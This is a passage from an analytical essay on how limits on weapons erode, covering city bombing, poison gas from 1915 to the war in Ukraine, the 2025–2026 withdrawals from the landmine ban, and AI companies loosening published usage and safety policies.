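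But the argument works less well for Tokyo than for Europe. If the norm had come to mean following a procedure, the air force broke it on 9 March, because it abandoned the procedure. The crews bombed at night, and they did not use a bombsight to pick out a particular plant or try to limit the damage to one. The planners had chosen the district largely because it would burn. The air force had also just removed the commander who most wanted to keep the old method.

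The idea of burning Japanese cities also predated the war with Japan. In November 1941 General George Marshall, the head of the army, told reporters in confidence that if war came, American bombers would set Japan's "paper cities" on fire and would not hesitate to bomb civilians. In 1943 the army built copies of Japanese workers' houses in the Utah desert to find out how best to burn them. These preparations are hard to reconcile with the view that the logic of precision bombing led the army's air forces to burn cities.

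In the Tokyo raid, the air force kept to the limit on bombing civilians only in its stated purpose. Goddard and Larkin discuss Sahr Conway-Lanz's argument that Americans came to judge bombing by whether they had intended to kill civilians. His account fits the raid better, but only if intention means the official aim, because anyone setting fire to that district would have expected its residents to die. The British Air Ministry made the same kind of claim about the purpose of its own raids without a precision doctrine, so the doctrine cannot be the only reason governments made such claims.

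The Nuremberg tribunal convicted no German leader for bombing cities. Telford Taylor, one of the American prosecutors, later explained that there was no basis for charges against Germans or Japanese because both sides had bombed cities, the Allies far more successfully.

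## Poison gas: used in 1915, withheld in 1939–1945

The limit on poison gas collapsed in the First World War but held between the main belligerents in the Second, even as their bombers burned each other's cities. In both wars, many of the same governments had to decide whether to use gas. Comparing the two helps rule out some explanations for why they withheld it after 1939, because anything equally true in 1915 cannot account for the difference.

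### The 1899 ban on gas shells

The Hague conference that adopted the balloon ban in 1899 also adopted a declaration on gas. Governments that accepted it agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The ban covered only projectiles, and only those with no purpose besides spreading gas.

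Unlike the balloon ban, the gas declaration had no expiry date. Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that it took effect on 4 September 1900. But it contained a general participation clause, and a state could withdraw on a year's notice. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, argued that nobody had yet developed gas shells and that choking soldiers was no crueller than drowning sailors with a torpedo.

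The Hague rules for land warfare separately forbade poison and poisoned weapons. According to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017), lawyers who discussed this rule before the war were mostly thinking of poisoned wells, poisoned food and the deliberate spread of disease, and hardly any of them considered gas.

### From tear gas to chlorine, 1914–1915

France had developed tear gas grenades before the war, and its police had used them to catch a gang of bank robbers. French troops tried them in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. Germany's first two attempts, both with shells, also failed.

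| Date | Attacker and place | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1914 | France, Western Front | Tear gas grenades | No useful effect |
| October 1914 | Germany, Neuve-Chapelle | 3,000 shells containing an irritant | No effect |
| 31 January 1915 | Germany, Bolimów, against Russia | 18,000 tear gas shells | The chemical failed to vaporise in the cold |
| 22 April 1915 | Germany, Ypres | Chlorine from 5,730 cylinders | French troops fled and the Allied line broke |
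| 25 September 1915 | Britain, Loos | Chlorine from about 5,500 cylinders | Some gas hung over or blew back into British trenches |
| February 1916 | France, Western Front | Chlorine from cylinders, and the war's first lethal gas shells, at Verdun | Germany replied with lethal gas shells of its own in March |

Scharre and Lamberth argue that Germany developed gas partly because it feared that France would use it first. Newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a new shell that killed without leaving a mark. The German army's official history, published in 1931, also says that the leadership had to prepare for enemy gas and did not want to be taken by surprise. Humphries and Maker edited a translation of the history's account of the battle. In *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (2007), they warn that the history is sometimes apologetic, particularly about the reasons for using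 gas.

Fear can explain why Germany began research, but it explains the choice of a lethal gas less well, because the known French weapon was an irritant. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, turned to lethal chemicals after Germany's own irritants failed. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and would sink into trenches. Falkenhayn also wanted to test the new weapon and to hide the transfer of German troops to the Eastern Front.

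Haber wanted to fire the chlorine in shells, but the army was short of ammunition, so crews dug steel cylinders into the front-line trenches near Ypres, in Belgium, and waited for the wind to blow towards the enemy. According to the official history, many commanders and soldiers distrusted the weapon or disapproved of it completely. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army nearby, pointed out that the wind usually blew from the west, so the Allies would benefit more if they used gas too.

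On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, after several postponements because of unfavourable winds, the crews released between 150 and 170 tons of chlorine along about six kilometres of front. The cloud drifted over French and Algerian troops who had no masks. German infantry followed it and captured 1,800 unwounded French soldiers and 51 guns. But Falkenhayn had not provided enough reserves to exploit the gap in the line, and the Allies kept Ypres.

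Friedrich and colleagues put the toll at about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured. Hughes (2015) reports in *The Independent* that 5,000 died within moments and another 10,000 were injured, but most historians' estimates are much lower. German troops attacked with gas again two days later, but made much less progress against Canadian soldiers with improvised protection.

### The German legal defence

Britain and France called the attack a violation of international law. Germany replied that the 1899 declaration banned only projectiles, and that a cylinder opened by hand was not one.

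As Scharre and Lamberth point out, Germany had already fired gas shells twice, so it had not been relying on the distinction between cylinders and projectiles. It also didn't choose cylinders to obey the declaration, since Haber had wanted shells. The German official history defends the earlier shells on the grounds that they also scattered metal fragments, so spreading gas was not their "exclusive" purpose. Together, these arguments would let Germany release gas from cylinders because they were not projectiles, and fire gas shells as long as the shells also did some other damage. Each argument fits the declaration's wording, but if both are accepted, the ban forbids almost nothing.

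The official history makes three further arguments:

1. The declaration may have lapsed in November 1914, when the Ottoman Empire, which the history describes as a non-signatory, entered the war. The Ottomans were Germany's ally, so Germany would have gained its freedom to use gas from the entry of a country on its own side.
2. France broke the law first, because its gas grenades had no purpose except to spread gas.
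3. Gas was no less humane than other weapons, since shellfire caused a higher proportion of casualties and most gassed soldiers recovered.

The argument based on the French grenades is the strongest of these, but it does not make Ypres a lawful reprisal. A reprisal has to be proportionate, and Germany answered an irritant with a gas that killed about a thousand people in one attack. The timing also counts against the argument, because Falkenhayn decided to supply chlorine cylinders in January 1915, before the French war ministry issued its instructions for using gas grenades on 21 February. None of these arguments applies to the separate rule against poison.

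### Retaliation and the growth of gas warfare

Within 48 hours of the German attack, French leaders decided to retaliate, with no real political debate. They considered the decision a military matter and believed the attack had released France from its promise. The British cabinet agreed only after several meetings and what one record calls "considerable discussion".

At Loos on 25 September 1915, the British army released chlorine although the wind was almost calm, because its commanders could not postpone the battle any longer. In the first three days, British gas injured more than 2,600 of the army's own soldiers and killed seven. But on the right of the attack, the gas helped two divisions advance.

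The 1899 declaration still had some influence after Ypres. In June 1915, France ordered shells filled with lethal hydrocyanic acid. Friedrich and colleagues report that the government put off using them, even though it had said it was no longer bound by the declaration, and note that they would have been an obvious violation. French gunners first fired them at Verdun in February 1916. By then, even the narrow limit the delegates had written had collapsed.

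Shells gradually replaced cylinders because they depended less on the wind. Armies also moved to more poisonous chemicals, first phosgene and then, from July 1917, mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask could not fully protect a soldier. By the end of the war, armies had used 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

Estimates of the number of gas victims vary widely. *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, gives 1.3 million casualties, including more than 90,000 deaths. Jones's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* puts the total at about half a million. Part of the uncertainty comes from the Russian figures, which historians still dispute. Even 90,000 deaths would be about half of one percent of the 17 million people killed in the war.

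Armies still considered gas useful at the end of the war, although it had not decided the outcome. In the last 16 months or so of the war, British casualty stations admitted about 161,000 gassed soldiers, of whom 1,859 died there. Treating the rest took up doctors and transport, and soldiers who wore masks for hours became exhausted and fought less well. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of the ammunition German artillery fired and a quarter of what British artillery fired. All the main belligerents planned to use more gas in 1919.

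### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

Some officers wanted to keep gas. General Amos Fries, who led the American Chemical Warfare Service, said that fighting with chemicals was "just as sportsman-like" as fighting with machine guns. But most opinion was against him. Governments first tried to ban gas in the Washington treaty of 1922, which also set rules for submarines, but the treaty failed. They repeated the ban in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

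The protocol banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials or devices. It did not mention projectiles or a weapon's sole purpose, so neither of Germany's main arguments about wording would have worked against it. It also had no general participation clause.

Many governments declared when they ratified the Geneva Protocol that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas. France and Britain also limited their promise to wars against countries that had also joined it. The protocol therefore worked as a promise not to use gas first, and governments could still make gas and keep it ready for retaliation. This made the protocol easier to accept for armies that distrusted their enemies, but it also gave armies a reason to keep large stocks, which would make gas easy to use if a government changed its mind.

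The United States and Japan both signed the protocol, but Japan did not ratify it until 1970 and the United States until 1975. So neither was bound by it during the Second World War, although both refrained from using gas against each other.

### Why the main belligerents withheld gas

All the major powers had chemical weapons during the Second World War, and some of their leaders thought using them might help. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and American planners considered it for an invasion of Japan.

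Both sides had good reason to fear retaliation if they used gas. In 1942 Churchill publicly warned Germany that Britain would retaliate if it used gas against the Soviet Union. Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would answer an enemy that did. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal that some Nazi leaders had wanted to use gas late in the war, but army officers thought this was insane because Allied aircraft could then gas German cities. Speer was on trial and wanted to appear sensible, but the fear was realistic by 1944. Germany had by then developed nerve agents and the Allies had not, but German leaders could not be sure the Allies lacked them.

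Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation for why gas was withheld in the Second World War. Rupprecht had warned of retaliation in 1915, and Germany used gas anyway. Britain and Germany each knew that the other could bomb its cities, which delayed the bombing of cities but did not prevent it. By the summer of 1945, Japan had almost no means of gassing Americans at home, although it could still have used gas against invading troops or the Chinese.

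Scharre and Lamberth consider gas's doubtful military value the main difference between the wars. In 1915 armies were desperate to break the trench stalemate and did not know what gas could do. By 1939 they knew that it would not change the outcome of a battle against troops with masks, and that the enemy would retaliate. As evidence, they report that Britain planned to use gas against ports the Germans had occupied, not against troops landing on beaches, where explosives would work better.

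But General Alan Brooke, who commanded Britain's home forces from July 1940, later wrote that he had intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches. The armies of 1918 had also valued gas enough to plan for more of it. The later certainty that gas was useless may even have arisen partly because nobody used it in the second war. James Edmonds, the British official historian of the First World War, wrote in 1947 that gas had "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose", and noted that nobody had used it in 1939–1945. That judgment contradicted much of what he had written before the second war.

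The argument that gas had little military value is also weaker for cities than for battlefields. Britain had given its civilians gas masks, but civilians generally had less protection than soldiers. The Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet had recommended attacking cities with gas and explosives together. In July 1944, after German flying bombs began hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany. He said he would want to use gas only if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. The chiefs advised against it because it would probably not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Their advice combined limited military value with fear of retaliation. Even if gas was useful, restraint made sense as long as retaliation would do more harm than the attacks would bring benefit.

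One explanation for the restraint is that armies were unprepared for gas warfare. The Trench (2018), a website about chemical and biological disarmament, argues that the 1925 ban pushed chemical weapons to the margins of military doctrine. Armies gradually forgot how to fight with gas, though they still knew how to make it, and their troops never again had the gas discipline of the First World War. Legro's work on military culture is consistent with this, since an army that considers gas foreign to its way of fighting will put little effort into learning to use it.

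This explanation fits the first years of the war better than the last. Armies that lacked gas in 1939 had several years to produce and train with it, and the size of their stocks shows that they prepared to some extent. The German army was hardly ready either when it used gas in April 1915. It had no standard gas mask, its crews were new, and its generals had not planned how to exploit a success. Poor preparation can delay a weapon's first use or make that use less effective, but it does not stop a government that badly wants to use it.

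**Dislike among officers and leaders.** Many soldiers hated gas, Hitler and other leaders had experienced it in the First World War, and Roosevelt condemned it publicly. But German officers had also disliked gas in 1915 and still carried out the attack. Churchill had few objections in principle, and in his 1944 request he called it absurd to consider morality when everyone had used gas in the previous war. Hitler's government murdered people with gas on an enormous scale, so general revulsion at the method was not what kept it from using gas in battle. Dislike may have mattered more indirectly, by leading armies to neglect gas between the wars and making some leaders less willing to consider it.

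**A clear threshold.** Scharre and Lamberth also stress that "no gas" was a simple rule. An enemy could dispute whether bombs that fell near a factory were aimed at the houses around it, but could hardly dispute the use of mustard gas. A government could also keep gas in depots under central control, whereas it had to give bombs to aircrews every night and rely on their judgement. A lost crew was therefore much less likely to start a gas war by mistake.

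German and Polish troops apparently did use gas in isolated cases in Poland in 1939, perhaps by accident or without orders. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the leak killed and injured many Allied sailors and civilians. Neither incident led to gas warfare, which suggests that a single release did not automatically trigger retaliation. Governments could let an incident pass because they could see that the enemy had not made gas its policy. It was much harder to judge the enemy's policy from bombs falling on a city.

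The 1899 rule had been far less clear, since it depended on whether the gas came from a shell or a cylinder and on whether the shell had any other purpose. But a clear rule only makes restraint easier for governments that already want it. The evidence best supports the view that leaders in 1939–1945 wanted restraint because they expected to gain little from gas and to suffer from retaliation, and that the simplicity of the later rule helped them keep to it.

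### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using mustard gas that December. Its aircraft dropped the gas in bombs and later sprayed it over troops, villages and livestock. Both countries had accepted the Geneva Protocol. Italy presented its methods as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured airman, but Ethiopia had no gas. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy over the invasion but left out oil, which the Italian army needed most.

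Japan used gas in China from 1937. Scharre and Lamberth describe the amounts as small, but Japanese forces used it repeatedly over several years. China had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. In 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate on China's behalf if Japan continued. Japan did not use gas as a regular weapon against American forces.

The Japanese army had the same officers, training and gas whether it was fighting China or the United States, so dislike of gas and lack of preparation cannot explain why it used gas against China but not the United States. Italy also used gas in Ethiopia but not against Britain a few years later. Both patterns are consistent with armies withholding gas from enemies who could retaliate. But Ethiopian and Chinese troops also had little protection, which made gas more effective against them, and the two cases cannot show how much each factor mattered. A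 clear threshold did not protect either country, because the attacker had little to fear from crossing it.

The pattern continued after 1945. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used them extensively against Iran in the 1980s, and the Syrian government later used them in its civil war, often against civilians without masks.

### The ban today

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, is much stricter than the Geneva Protocol. It bans developing, producing and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and its members must destroy any they have. They therefore cannot lawfully enforce the ban by threatening to retaliate in kind, the threat that probably did most to restrain the main belligerents in 1939–1945. Instead, the convention relies on inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the United States destroyed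 the last of the stocks that members had declared.

Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons they know about. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons again afterwards.

The war in Ukraine is now the most serious test of the ban. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front in Ukraine in 2024, and the OPCW reported further findings in February and June 2025. The OPCW did not say in its reports who had used it. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services accused Russia of using tear gas widely and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Dutch government linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons. Russia denies using them and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

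If the Dutch and German findings are right, the Russian army is now routinely breaking the ban. Ukrainian soldiers report that Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches to force soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them. According to the German official history, Germany's first experiments with gas in 1914 had the same purpose.

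## Withdrawal from the landmine ban, 2025–2026

Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. None of them was at war, so the treaty allowed them to withdraw. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and was laying mines across Ukraine, and they wanted to have mines too in case Russia attacked them. Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war, so it announced that it had suspended the treaty.

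### What the treaty forbids and what it achieved

Governments adopted the Ottawa Convention in September 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy the mines they own, clear mined land and help victims. The ban covers mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes close, which *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls "victim-activated" mines. Mines designed to stop vehicles remain legal.

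The treaty has no general participation clause, so it binds a member even in a war against an enemy that uses mines freely. That enemy could be a powerful country, since the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and South Korea all stayed out of the treaty, according to TRT World's *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines*.

Even without them, the treaty achieved a lot. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two members have cleared all the mined land they knew of. In Cambodia, mine casualties fell from more than 4,300 in 1996 to fewer than 100 a year over the past decade. Not all of that drop is due to the treaty, because Cambodia's long war ended in 1998.

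### The five withdrawals

Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the country is in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal has no effect until the conflict ends. A government therefore has to leave while it is at peace. If Russia had attacked Lithuania in the autumn of 2025 and the fighting had lasted past 27 December, the ban would have applied to Lithuania for the rest of the war.

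| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ichikawa (2025), the Japanese diplomat then presiding over the members' meetings, noted in *Statement by the 22MSP President* that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had already announced in March that they would recommend leaving, as Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*.

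All five governments said their security had worsened, but their arguments differed slightly. Lithuania made the fullest military case, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It expected anti-personnel mines, alongside other mines and weapons, to slow an invasion, strengthen its lines of barriers and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It also pointed out that Ukraine's membership in the treaty had not stopped Russia from mining Ukrainian land. Latvia argued in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that nothing else could replace what the mines would add to its defences.

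Estonia wanted the "broadest possible flexibility of action" and called its withdrawal a limited and proportionate response (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Finland gave the shortest explanation, saying that it wanted to be ready for a long, large-scale war, and did not mention Russia (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Poland feared that an enemy would exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025).

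Russia was already outside the treaty when the Baltic states joined, and still outside when Finland and Poland joined in 2012. All five countries accepted the asymmetry while a war with Russia seemed unlikely. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made them think they might have to fight at that disadvantage.

Lithuania had already left the convention banning cluster munitions for similar reasons. These weapons are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill people much as mines do. Lithuania was among the first countries to sign the convention, in 2008, and explained in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) that it had hoped the rest of its region would follow. The region did not, and Russia used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Lithuania also argued that newer designs leave fewer unexploded bomblets. It had never owned cluster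 munitions, so it was leaving to be able to acquire them. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025.

Having Russia as a neighbour did not by itself force a government to leave the mine treaty. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in and, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Norway's land border with Russia is about as long as Poland's, though Poland also borders Belarus, Russia's ally.

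### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine had begun to depart from the treaty's terms before it claimed to suspend the treaty. It asked the United States for anti-personnel mines and received them in November and December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), although the treaty bars members from acquiring them. In June 2025 Ukraine announced that it would withdraw, but Article 20 would have delayed the withdrawal until the end of the war.

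Parliament then voted to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression stopped completely, with 299 deputies in favour (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). On 18 July Ukraine informed the UN in a single sentence (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). The notice cited the Vienna Convention of 1969, which governs treaties, but did not specify an article.

Ukraine's own law was more specific, relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In rare cases, that article lets a country suspend a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, assessed this and the other possible grounds for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026).

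The mine treaty has no provision on suspension. A lawyer could argue that a country entitled to leave the treaty may also suspend it, since suspension is a smaller step, but the wartime limit on leaving would then apply to suspension too. Ukraine also could not rely on a breach by Russia, because Russia never joined the treaty and so was not bound by it.

The remaining argument was a change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Kolb thinks Ukraine could argue that it never expected to fight an invader who used mines while it could not. But no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention took effect, and governments wrote the ban on using mines with war in mind. Ukraine would also have had to consult the other members of the landmine treaty first. Kolb concludes that the landmine treaty still binds Ukraine, though he does not completely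 rule out the Article 62 argument.

Switzerland, Norway, Austria, Belgium, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected to Ukraine's announcement. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines, but held that the announcement had no legal effect. In December 2025 the members met in Geneva and adopted a report stating that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them.

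They settled the legal question, but Ukraine did not comply. According to Human Rights Watch, it has since acquired, produced and used newly assembled anti-personnel mines, some of them delivered by drone. Ukraine is openly violating the ban while claiming to act lawfully, whereas the five states that withdrew can truthfully say they broke no rule.

### Production and casualties since the exits

Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the total number the treaty's members have destroyed. Production could begin at the end of 2026. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of placing mines along the country's borders and exporting them to allies.

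Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028. Campaigners quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* say Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about production, and Latvia reportedly wants to buy mines with EU funds. None of the five withdrawing countries is on Human Rights Watch's list of countries that have recently used mines. The list consists of Ukraine and four countries that never joined the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

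Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the victims. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes these to Myanmar's civil war and to Syrians going home to contaminated land.

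The European withdrawals did not cause this increase. *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, listed them among the causes of the high casualties in 2024. But the first notices came in June 2025, and none of the five states had laid any new mines. Any casualties from their decisions will come later, and mostly in their own countries.

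American policy has also loosened. The Biden administration at first aimed to join the treaty, but in November 2024 it approved the transfer of mines to Ukraine. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty would not have forbidden those mines even if the United States had been a member.

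The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined the treaty while the five were leaving, and it now has 162 members. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praises Lebanon for joining during a conflict on its own territory. Lebanon is a useful but not very strong counterexample to the idea that war always drives governments away from limits. The war was between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah, so the Lebanese government probably gave up less by joining than Poland would have by staying.

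### Would the mines be worth it?

The military case for withdrawal is strongest for small countries that might have to delay a much larger army until their allies arrive. Anti-personnel mines make it harder for soldiers on foot to clear other obstacles, and they slow infantry or force them to go around. Military analysts told Reuters that leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. A government that waited for an invasion before leaving would be too late, because of Article 20 and because its factories would need time to make the mines.

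Critics doubt that anti-personnel mines add much. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said that while Poland was deciding to withdraw, nobody presented data showing that these mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. According to Portal Obronny, military experts credit whole belts of obstacles instead. Lithuania probably agrees, since it wants the mines as one part of such a defence. The dispute is over how much less effective a belt of trenches, barriers and antivehicle mines would be without anti-personnel mines. None of the five withdrawal notices includes a figure for this, and Estonia described the mines' usefulness as an "assumption".

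To reduce the danger to civilians, Lithuania promised to fence and mark minefields, have soldiers watch them, keep records of where the mines are, and begin clearing them as soon as active fighting ends. It also remains a party to a 1996 protocol that restricts the use of mines without banning them all. These precautions would help if soldiers laid the mines before a war and kept control of the area, but much less if they laid them in a hurry under fire or if the enemy captured the land and the records.

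Croatia finished clearing all its known minefields in 2026, almost three decades after its war, at a cost of more than €1.2 billion. When treaty members met in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December that year, its interior minister, Davor Božinović, said he understood the security concerns of the countries that had left. But he said minefields had not decided the outcome of Croatia's offensives in 1995, and that mines had killed or injured more than 600 people there since 1996, as Dalmacija Danas reports in *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje*. One war cannot show that mines would fail against Russia, but Croatia's experience shows that a country may have to pay for clearing them for decades, whatever their military effect.

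At the same meeting, the ICRC (2026) called for condemnation of any use of anti-personnel mines by anyone, in any circumstances. MAG, a British charity that clears mines, also regretted the withdrawals, but it acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears.

### Leaving before the war

Governments abandoned the limits on submarines and city bombing during wars, and usually blamed the enemy for breaking them first. The five governments that left the mine treaty had not been attacked, so they could not call their withdrawal a reprisal, and they did not try to. Russia's use of mines against another country was reason enough for them. The treaty had no general participation clause, which would have released them automatically in a war with Russia, so they had to withdraw beforehand by written notice.

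Article 20 prevents members from dropping the ban during a war, when mines become tempting. But it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave early, even though the war may never come. Kolb raises the related concern that countries may refuse to join such treaties if they could not leave during a war. Letting members leave in wartime would solve that problem, but they could then drop the ban when civilians most need it, so no wording of the exit clause avoids both risks.

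The norm has not collapsed among the treaty's 162 members, most of which still have no mines and are not seeking any. But Poland and Finland have abandoned it, at least for production and stockpiling, and now treat acquiring mines as ordinary defence policy. They made this change before laying any mines, so an outsider who waited for a violation would have missed it.

Other members had six months to change the five governments' minds. At least 22 expressed concern, as did more than 100 Nobel laureates, but all five withdrawals went ahead. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in *Secretary-General, Addressing States Parties to Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, Urges Stronger Resolve* that any weakening of the treaty could start "a dangerous race to the bottom". So far, only Russia's neighbours have withdrawn.

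Acquiring mines also does not give Poland a threat of retaliation like the one that helped deter gas attacks in 1939–1945. Its mines would lie mainly in Polish soil, so they might make an invasion harder, but they give Russia little reason not to lay its own.

A country that leaves the treaty lawfully can rejoin it, and in June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the five that withdrew to do so soon. If Poland rejoined, it would have to destroy its mines a second time. It had finished dismantling its previous stockpile in 2016, according to Sandboxx.

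## Limits that AI companies set themselves and later loosened

An AI company can change the limits in its published policy as soon as its leaders agree, without the notice period that the landmine treaty requires. Three leading American companies loosened their limits between January 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, deleted a ban on military use. Google dropped a pledge not to work on weapons or on some kinds of surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready.

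### OpenAI's ban on military use, January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's rules for customers banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept (2024), which first noticed the change, wrote that this wording seemed to rule out any official use by the US defence department. The new rules banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" and kept "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. An army that used ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries would apparently have broken the old rules but not the new ones.

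OpenAI gave several reasons for the change. It wrote in its changelog that it aimed "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. OODA Loop reported that a spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. The most specific reason, reported in Verdict, was that OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said it was unclear whether its ban on "military" use allowed this.

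That ambiguity was real, but OpenAI could have resolved it with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it removed the whole ban on military use. It did not cite competition as a reason.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, February 2025

Google made its pledge in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, Google did not renew the contract and committed not to develop weapons. Its principles ruled out AI for weapons designed to hurt people and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025).

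Google removed these promises on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025) to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, among other things. An outsider could have checked a weapons contract against the old text, but the new text describes a procedure that happens mostly inside the company, so it is much harder to tell when Google has broken it. American air officers made a similar change in the 1930s and 1940s, when they began judging a bombing raid by how the crews aimed.

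Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, that there was a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025), and that democracies should lead. This was mainly an argument about rivalry between countries, although it also suited a company competing for government work. According to another report in Fortune (2025), the post did not mention the promises Google had dropped, and the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

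### Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to apply stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed protections, called ASL-3, against misuse and theft.

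The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set out what the company would do:

1. It would test each notably more capable model. If it could not show that the model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.
2. If it could not apply the required safeguards immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.
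3. If those also failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model.
4. It would not train equally or more capable models in the meantime. If it found that it was doing so, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

The promise predates this wording. Anthropic's original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

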